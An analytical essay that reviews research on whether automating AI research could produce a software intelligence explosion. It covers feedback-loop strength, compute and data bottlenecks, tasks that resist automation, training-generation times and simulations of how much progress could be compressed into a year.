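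They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Judging from past models, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points have to more than double the company's research effort, which works out to roughly 15% more effort per point.

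Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller, at about 9% per point. This comes from spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in 2026 over the 16 points by which Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not been accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

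On these figures, though, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, a much smaller gap than Naam's. Lower estimates of how much AI helps make the gap larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers by METR in which the reported gains were between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. The table applies their formula to these figures, assuming in each case that the gain built up over the same 16 points. It also shows the effect of using the higher values of r from Ho and Whitfill's paper counts. Progress accelerates only where the result is above 1:

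| Reported gain from AI | Gain per point | Loop strength if r = 1 | If r = 1.39 | If r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.07 |

Naam's range corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which matches the smallest reported gain combined with one of the two lower values of r. With the largest reported gain, which is fourfold, and the value of r for language models, the loop is already just strong enough. That combination is unlikely because the fourfold figure is very probably too high. Even an accurate figure for how much AI helps researchers would overstate the gain in research as a whole, since research also depends on compute for experiments.

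The value of r is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues base theirs on an estimate that pretraining software becomes three times as efficient each year. They also cite an estimate that AI software as a whole improves tenfold each year. Assuming the same growth in research inputs, that would raise r to about 2.1. A third estimate they cite, for models trained with little compute, is only a 1.5-fold improvement a year, which would reduce r to about 0.4.

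The calculation also averages over a period in which the feedback was probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the most recent point of capability added 15% to research effort, an average of 9% since early 2025 would not show it.

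In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper with others, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much an increase in AI capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and Naam's calculation has to rely on the same link. His evidence is good reason to doubt that the loop was already sustaining itself in September 2026, but a shortfall of 5 to 10 times is near the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the data.

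### Where the assumptions part

A feedback loop that is too weak today could still be strong enough after full automation, because each improvement speeds up more of the work as AI takes over more tasks. So Chan and colleagues could be right that r is above 1 even if Naam is also right that the present loop falls short.

Researchers disagree about how strong the loop can become. Cunningham and colleagues suggest calculating its strength from how many extra AI researchers an improvement in capability is worth and what share of research spending goes on running AI researchers. If companies spend their money efficiently, that share shows how much research effort depends on AI labour rather than on human staff or compute for experiments.

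The best available estimate is that one point on the capabilities index is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. A doubling of software efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, would then be worth about two to four times as many researchers. Chan and colleagues assume it is worth twice as many, which looks reasonable, or even low, on this evidence. But the estimate combines two older studies of different tasks and different generations of models, so it could easily be wrong.

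The share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers may matter more. With r at 1, the strength of the loop is one to two times that share. If the share were a tenth, the strength would be 0.1 to 0.2, again as low as Naam's figure. If it were a third, roughly the share that Ho and Whitfill attribute to human researchers at OpenAI, the strength would be 0.3 to 0.65. The loop could sustain itself only if the share rose above half, or if r were higher.

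Chan and colleagues' model avoids this problem by leaving out compute for experiments. AI labour is then the only input, so its share is 100%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that allowing for a fixed supply of compute could reduce their estimates of r by about two-thirds, which would put all of them below 1. So the argument is more about how much progress additional researchers can make without additional chips than about whether AI can do researchers' work.

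Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies can spend on more compute and data to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so by itself. That acceleration would be slower, though, and would no longer count as a software intelligence explosion.

### How an acceleration could stall

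Meeting the condition at one moment doesn't ensure that progress will keep accelerating. AI will probably help much more with some parts of model training than with others, especially those where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". For example, if a company's low-level code uses its chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at best double that figure. Progress might accelerate while AI makes these gains, then slow once they run out.

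The spurt would last longer if there were more room for improvement, as there is with some algorithms. Researchers have already improved some of these by several orders of magnitude. It would also last longer if AI became good at the harder parts of the work before it ran out of easy ones. A company in the middle of a spurt might find it hard to tell whether either would happen.

An acceleration could also remain narrow. The feedback loop needs only the skills that help AI systems find better algorithms, and these may improve much faster than other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might then advance rapidly in software and mathematics, and perhaps in computational chemistry, but slowly in fields where data are scarce or results take a long time to check.

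Such a gap might not last. An AI system working only to improve its benchmark results might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. That could quickly extend the progress to fields where a lack of data had held AI back.

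## Limits set by compute, data and tasks that resist automation

Researchers need chips to test their ideas and data to train models, and AI may be unable to do some of their work for years. The growth equation leaves out these limits because it assumes that AI labour alone can produce research. Any one of them could stop the feedback loop from accelerating, even if estimates from past research put r above 1.

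### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month. If it automates research and has the equivalent of a million researchers, the chips still allow only 1,000 experiments a month, so there are 1,000 researchers for each experiment instead of one.

How much this helps depends on whether thinking can replace experimenting. The extra researchers might compare many more designs before choosing one, catch mistakes before a run starts and learn more from each result. If they can learn from 1,000 experiments what used to take 100,000, labour and compute are substitutes. But if nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without trying it, most of the million researchers will be waiting for results. Labour and compute are then complements, and adding researchers without adding compute speeds up progress very little.

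Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a company that wants to keep its costs down will increase its compute per researcher. Values above 1 mean that the two are substitutes, and values below 1 mean that they are complements. A standard formula combines compute (K) and labour (L) into total research effort, here with equal weights:

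research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If both inputs start at 1 and labour then rises a thousandfold, the formula gives very different results for different values of σ:

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers | Most that unlimited researchers could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 15 times | About 270 times |
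| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | About 330 times | No limit |

If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. But when σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling is so high that some other limit would probably slow progress first.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It uses 27 observations of staff numbers, wages, compute and the cost of renting chips, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of this response implies a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

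Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that experiments are informative only if they are close in size to the leading models. The number of such experiments a company can run depends on how much research compute it has relative to the compute needed to train a leading model. With this change, the same data give a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

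The two estimates have opposite implications because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A unit of compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, which implies that the companies were using compute to replace labor. But the leading models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Measured by that price, the same spending implies that the companies couldn't easily do without compute.

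If σ is 2.58, a software intelligence explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is near zero, Whitfill and Wu calculate that an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The exact ratio matters less than whether it changed. Holding it constant especially weakens the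 estimate near zero, because the number of near-frontier experiments then never changes, and the effect of changing it can't be estimated from the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The higher estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as similar to the others, but it is below the threshold of 1, though not clearly different from it.

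Their more lasting contribution is to show how much depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the leading models. Researchers already avoid some of this growth by training a series of small models and extending the trend to predict how a large one will perform. If they could predict accurately from runs that use a thousandth of the compute, they could try a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-sized run.

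That would be a large gain, but it would happen only once. If labour and compute are strong complements, researchers have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments for progress to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve predictions from small experiments, and that some algorithmic progress needs no experiments.

More efficient software also makes experiments need less compute, but this benefit shrinks if the company trains better models. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models as capable as today's. But if it uses the same chips to train a better leading model, testing ideas on models close to the new one will take as much compute as before.

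An easy way to learn more would be to ask research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. A more expensive option is to give teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their results.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments could also mislead researchers about which ideas are best. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without several of the main techniques introduced in those years. Together, the techniques gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for techniques they did not test still left the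 total below a hundredfold.

Much of the missing progress seems to come from techniques that work better the more compute a company uses. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

They then extended these trends to the amount of compute that leading models used in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold gain comes from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on, because the older rule for choosing this balance wasted little compute in small models but a lot in large ones. The remaining techniques add a 2.6-fold gain. Together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or nearly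 12 doublings, more than ten of which come from the two changes that depend on scale.

Estimates of r from past research may be too high for a fixed stock of chips, because some measured efficiency gains depend on growing compute. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but its measured advantage over older networks kept growing for years as companies bought more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that share the same improved design. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers trained with the same compute, they are always twice as efficient, so there is no yearly progress.

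*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which produced the 22,000-fold estimate, found little sign of such an effect. Its statistical models could allow algorithms to change how quickly performance improves with scale, but such changes accounted for almost none of the measured progress. However, the study relied on past language models, and compute grew steadily while algorithms improved, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues compare the algorithms directly, so they are better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

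The exact size of the advantage is much less certain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, so the 352-fold figure depends on a trend continuing far beyond the range tested. The experiments also did not cover better training data or the newer methods that train models to reason at length.

Gundlach and colleagues worry that a company short of compute might never discover an algorithm as important as the transformer, because its benefits would look modest in small tests. Their results are somewhat reassuring, since even their smallest comparisons favoured the transformer by a wide margin, and they could see the gap growing without training any large models. An algorithm that performs worse at small scale but better at large scale would be much harder to find.

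Finding such an algorithm would still not provide the compute needed to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, past some point, better algorithms don't help at all without more compute.

### Data and contact with the real world

Companies trained their early language models mainly on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Examples written by human experts will also become less useful as AI systems overtake the experts.

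In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models generate their own training data. For example, a model might write 100 solutions to a difficult problem, of which three reach the correct answer. A computer picks out those three, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the same way. Next time, perhaps 20 of its 100 solutions are correct, and it can start to solve problems that were too hard before.

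The check is essential to this process because it identifies which of the model's attempts to learn from. Without it, training a model on its own output would reinforce its mistakes along with its successes.

Most work has no such check. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this would prevent automated AI research from quickly producing a system that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to score better and better on tests while gaining much less ability outside it.

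Reed starts from the idea that AI models get good at what they can practise. The internet contains a lot of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them, which makes those jobs hard to learn from text. Code is an exception because a program is the work itself rather than a description of it.

One reply is that better algorithms will learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that this doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. Simulations might provide some, but their designers would need to define success, which is difficult even in programming. On SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software problems, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

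He also makes a more speculative argument about markets. Customers reveal what they want only by choosing between real products, so an AI system could not work it out in advance, however intelligent. It would have to enter the market and learn from the results. Reed credits a similar view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has written that AI will need a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which systems improve by doing many kinds of work throughout the economy.

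If this is right, a company could not create a generally superhuman system in secret. It would first have to deploy its AI in many businesses, where many people would see what it could do. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what companies do with AI internally.

But feedback is fast in AI research. An AI agent can change some training code, run it on a small model and measure whether the model learns faster. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can quickly identify which changes accelerate their own progress, while in biology they may have to rely on slower and more expensive experiments. Reed's argument is therefore mainly about which abilities the software feedback loop would produce, and it is compatible with a very fast acceleration in AI research itself.

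The loop could also help make the missing training data. Reed notes that Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, describes each environment as a week's work for an engineer trying to fix a single weakness. The work is slow for people, but it is largely software work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design these environments.

The disagreement then comes down to whether AI researchers could invent a system that learns unfamiliar jobs quickly. Reed doubts that they could recognise such a system without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a company can test for fast learning with any new task whose results it can check, such as a newly invented game or programming language. Success would not prove that the system could run a large business, but it would be evidence of more than skill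 at one test. The leading companies also have paying customers, so their models are less cut off from the world than Reed imagines.

Reed's argument about timing is more convincing, because even a system that learns quickly has to wait for a drug trial to finish or for customers to respond. But skills with fast feedback could become superhuman much sooner, and Chan and colleagues count hacking as one of these skills. A company could therefore have a dangerous system long before it had one that was good at everything.

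### The work left to people

Even with enough chips and data, an AI research workforce might depend on people for some of the work. By Amdahl's law, if people do a share h of it at their old speed and AI does the rest s times as fast as before, research as a whole speeds up by

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/h:

| Share left to people | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast | Maximum speed-up |
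|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If people still do 10% of the work, making AI ten times faster at the rest achieves nearly half of the possible gain in overall speed. Making it ten times faster again less than doubles the overall speed. After that, a company gains far more by automating some of the remaining work than by speeding up what it has already automated.

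A test by METR suggests that some of the remaining work is hard to automate. In the test, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers had already made a lot of progress. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but had nearly stopped finding them by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each additional 1% of speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The evidence on the agents comes from a single run, but it fits a pattern in which AI quickly finds the easy improvements and people have to find the rest.

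The tenfold limit assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for slow progress on the others, which is often too strict. For example, if people are slow to choose promising ideas, AI agents might test many more of the less promising ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which extra work on some tasks can partly make up for slow progress on others. If 10% of the work were left to people, the ceiling would be about 370-fold rather than tenfold, using the model's central value for this substitution.

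The share left to people could also keep shrinking. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 20-fold even under the strict assumption, and if it halves again, to 40-fold. Progress could therefore keep accelerating without AI ever taking over every task, as long as it took over more of them quickly enough.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, with feedback loops through software, chips and investment. In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps accelerating, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

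In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Automating 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in producing ordinary goods and services, because hardware research has historically hit diminishing returns much more slowly than other research.

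These thresholds are surprisingly low because they leave out the possibility that the remaining tasks will hold back output. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their paper, Davidson and colleagues explain that the 13% figure assumes an abundance of some tasks can always make up for a shortage of others. Suppose AI does 13% of a sector's tasks and produces a thousand times as much of them. Under this assumption, total output rises about 2.5-fold and can keep rising without limit. If every task were strictly necessary, output would rise by at most 15%. The 13% threshold therefore doesn't answer the objection that the other 87% of tasks would hold back growth.

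The better answer is a separate result from Davidson and colleagues. They accept that such bottlenecks are important and would make AI-driven growth trail off at any fixed level of automation, but they show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this slowdown. Chan and colleagues consider this indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow progress. The result also includes hardware improvements, so it describes a broader and probably slower process than a software intelligence explosion.

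Tadepalli asks how fast automation would have to be to cause an explosion in AI research alone, with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. In this model, the share of work that only people can do has to shrink fast enough, and AI systems also have to become efficient enough for the same chips to do much more work. If AI took over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a company would only spread the same amount of AI labour over more work.

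No public list shows which AI research tasks AI still can't do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast those tasks are disappearing. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to people.

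Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more compute accounts for the rest. Even after allowing for this, the work left to people shrinks about 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires. If more output on one task could not make up at all for less on another, the work left to people would still shrink about 1.35 times as fast as required.

Efficiency is much closer to the threshold, with a central estimate of 1.07 times what an explosion requires and a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the uncertain numbers, both requirements are met 49% of the time, and efficiency is the tighter requirement 80% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

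On these estimates, tasks that resist automation are less of an obstacle than the need for ever more efficient AI. The estimates' weak point is the assumption that short tasks are easy for AI and long ones are hard. An expert may need only a few minutes to choose the next experiment, but Claude models seldom improved on the choices of Anthropic's researchers when those were already good. If this kind of judgement improves slowly, longer time horizons will not remove the bottleneck. Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, so a company could meet both requirements and still have millions of AI researchers without enough chips to run their experiments.

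## How sudden and how large the jump could be

The growth equation behind the 17-month example assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a company has to build a better AI system before that system can do any research. Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date or can only become very fast.

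### Very fast growth and infinite growth

Exponential growth has a constant rate, so software that improves by 10% this month also improves by 10% next month. Growth is faster than exponential if the rate rises without limit. Ord calls the most extreme case singular growth, where the curve passes every finite level before a particular date. In the standard equation, all faster-than-exponential growth is singular, but Ord shows that this isn't true if each round of the feedback loop takes time.

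Suppose that software improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the software is about 310 times as good after a year and 81 million times as good after two. With continuous compounding, growth follows the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. This curve is finite on every future date, although someone who applied the standard equation to the first three months might conclude that it was heading for infinity.

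A finite number of finite improvements always gives a finite result. To reach infinity by a certain date, AI would therefore have to go round the feedback loop infinitely many times before then, which is possible only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. In Solomonoff's example, where each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, they do:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

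Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. It isn't enough for the rounds to get shorter and shorter. They also have to shrink fast enough. If they lasted two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, with round n taking 2/n years, their total length would eventually exceed any limit. The table compares these cases, assuming that every round doubles the speed of AI:

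| Type of growth | Length of the first four rounds | Rounds finished within 4 years | Rounds finished within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 24, 24, 24 and 24 months | 2 | 5 |
| Faster than exponential | 24, 12, 8 and 6 months | 3 | 82 |
| Singular | 24, 12, 6 and 3 months | No limit | No limit |

Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends much more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on the size of each improvement. A fixed gain per round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, but otherwise no finite gain per round is enough, even one that grows enormously each time.

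This result is useful because it shows which quantity to watch. Ord argues that nobody can confirm or rule out singular growth from a few months of rising growth rates without strong assumptions about later growth, because slow growth can give way to much faster growth.

### How long a round takes today

Ord's examples of generation times range from decades, for a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model. That software includes the model's instructions, its tools and the programs that manage its work.

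Pretraining, which produces a base model, is the slowest part of the software loop. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. In November, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cited outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, and guessed that OpenAI's last two base models came five to six months apart. The gap can be longer than the run because researchers also need time to find and test improvements.

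Until recently, training runs were getting longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that their length had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expected it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. A longer run does more computing, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and algorithms. The faster chips and algorithms improve, the more improvement a long run misses. If software improved ten times as fast as Epoch AI assumed, the limit would be about one month. So in an intelligence explosion, companies would have a strong reason to shorten their runs.

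Later training, such as reinforcement learning, has a shorter cycle. Epoch AI lists three OpenAI models that set new capability records: GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex eight weeks later and GPT-5.4 Pro four weeks after that. Release dates are only a rough guide to the length of the cycle, since a company can work on several models at once and choose when to release them.

Changes to the software around a model are the quickest to make, but Ord expects their benefits to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. An agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions may find some improvements, but its underlying abilities don't change.

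### Whether every generation has to start from scratch

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that having to pretrain each new AI system, for example in a three-month run, would slow an acceleration in AI progress without preventing it, because better algorithms can also make training shorter. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time.

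Forethought roughly estimates that, without retraining, software quality would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. To keep training from slowing this down, the company would use a sixth doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so the acceleration would take about 20% longer. In a more extreme case, where a single doubling of software quality doubled the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings and halve the acceleration.

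This assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a case in which full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Under one set of assumptions, the simulated software went to infinity in about 16 months, compared with five months if no retraining was needed. When the first run took 30 days instead of 100, it took 10 months.

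The infinity comes from the model's unrealistic assumption that a company updates its AI continuously, with no minimum time for a round. The comparison is still useful. If full automation came as a surprise, long training runs would slow the explosion, and it would be unlikely to finish within ten months. If automation came gradually, companies would probably have shortened their runs already, so training time would slow the explosion less.

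A company can also improve an existing model without a new pretraining run, through later training, better tools and cheaper ways of running the model. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came entirely from later training.

Reinforcement learning made a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, although the two models had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect this kind of gain.

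But SemiAnalysis attributes those 18 months of progress partly to a large increase in compute for reinforcement learning. With a fixed stock of chips, a company could repeat that increase only by taking compute from something else. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, later training could keep progress going between base models but would eventually need a better base model.

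Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the four years before. In Ord's terms, this could mean bigger improvements per generation, shorter generations or both, but only shorter generations would bring AI closer to singular growth.

### From human speed to machine speed

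Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could reduce the generation time to zero, since each improvement would take some minimum amount of time. He therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases.

At first, people do all the research and progress is exponential at a human pace. AI then takes over more of the work and each round of research gets shorter, so progress becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but at a machine pace. Finally, it slows and levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

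If no round of Solomonoff's loop could take less than a month, the first five rounds would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one would take a month. After four years, when the original calculation reaches infinity, AI would be 64 times as fast as at the start. Its speed would then double every month, about a 4,000-fold increase per year. If the ceiling were a million times the starting speed, AI could reach it a little over a year later.

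Nobody knows how capable an intelligence explosion could make AI. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. The limit might be well below that of a perfect reasoner if silicon chips or neural networks are far less efficient than the best possible alternatives. Missing training data could hold back particular skills, and the AI that starts the process might have weaknesses that it can't overcome. Ord warns against assuming that every explosion would end at the same level or produce something close to omniscience.

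### How many years of progress could fit into one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least ten years into one. By their count, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and three years separated GPT-3.5 from o3. In a software intelligence explosion, a jump of that size would start from AI systems that could already do all the work of AI research.

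They assume that AI has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand the results. The simulation then goes forward one doubling of software quality at a time, using values drawn from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
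| Returns to research effort, adjusted for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The adjusted returns are λ/β multiplied by the share of research that depends on labour rather than compute, which Davidson and Houlden set at one half. As before, progress accelerates if the result is above 1. The returns fall slightly with each doubling and reach zero at the ceiling, so even an explosion that accelerates at first must eventually slow down.

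Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress and compute with the other half. With compute fixed, software has to improve at six times its recent pace to deliver three years of overall progress in one, and at 20 times that pace to deliver ten. The initial speed-up could do this even if progress never accelerated afterwards. The last column of the table gives the chance of that, using the same range of initial speed-ups but no further feedback and no ceiling:

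| Progress | Time | Chance in the simulations | Chance from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same with and without the feedback loop. In the simulations, feedback speeds up some explosions, while diminishing returns and the ceiling slow others. Feedback matters much more for the shortest bursts, where it roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months.

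The 60% estimate therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up, and the evidence for that is largely guesses by people who have never worked with such a system. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply software progress would be about ten times as fast. When they estimated the benefits separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined speed-up was 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight because earlier AI systems would probably have found many of the easy improvements.

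Their estimate of the returns to research effort is also fragile. They began with 1.4, from data on computer vision, and doubled it because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. After several other adjustments, they arrived at 1.2. Without the doubling, the result would be below 1, which would mean software progress slows down from the start.

The total possible gain in efficiency is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in 30 years of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain. They expect that much larger gains are possible, partly because a person sees very little data for the size of the brain and spends only a fraction of the time learning relevant skills. They allow for a total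 gain of between a million-fold and 10 quadrillion-fold. The largest past gain they cite is about 100-fold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

Adding retraining hardly changed the simulations' results, because in them training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no minimum. Under that assumption, a twentyfold speed-up would require a three-month run to finish in less than five days. If Ord is right that generation times have a minimum, ten years of progress in one year is less likely than the simulations suggest, unless companies can get most of it from later training. The objection is weaker for three years of progress in one, since a sixfold speed-up would leave about two weeks for each run.

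Davidson and Houlden contrast their estimates with more extreme views on either side. Bostrom found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several further tenfold improvements, but they have little confidence in their exact numbers.

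### Efficiency and general ability

A "sudden jump" in these models is a steep climb over months. Someone following the work inside the company might see steady improvement from week to week, while someone who saw only a new model every six months would see much larger steps. If ten years of progress at the recent pace took one year, each new model would bring about five years' worth.

The models measure progress in software quality, which can rise because a company has more AI researchers or better ones. Davidson and Houlden convert both into an equivalent number of researchers. This lets them track the speed of research but reveals little about what else the AI can do.

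Ord gives a reason to be careful even when a measure of ability rises sharply. Suppose an AI system goes from one mistake in every 100 tasks to one in every 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises 100-fold, but the success rate only rises from 99% to 99.99%. If the system stopped making mistakes altogether, the number of tasks between them would be infinite, while the success rate would be 100%.

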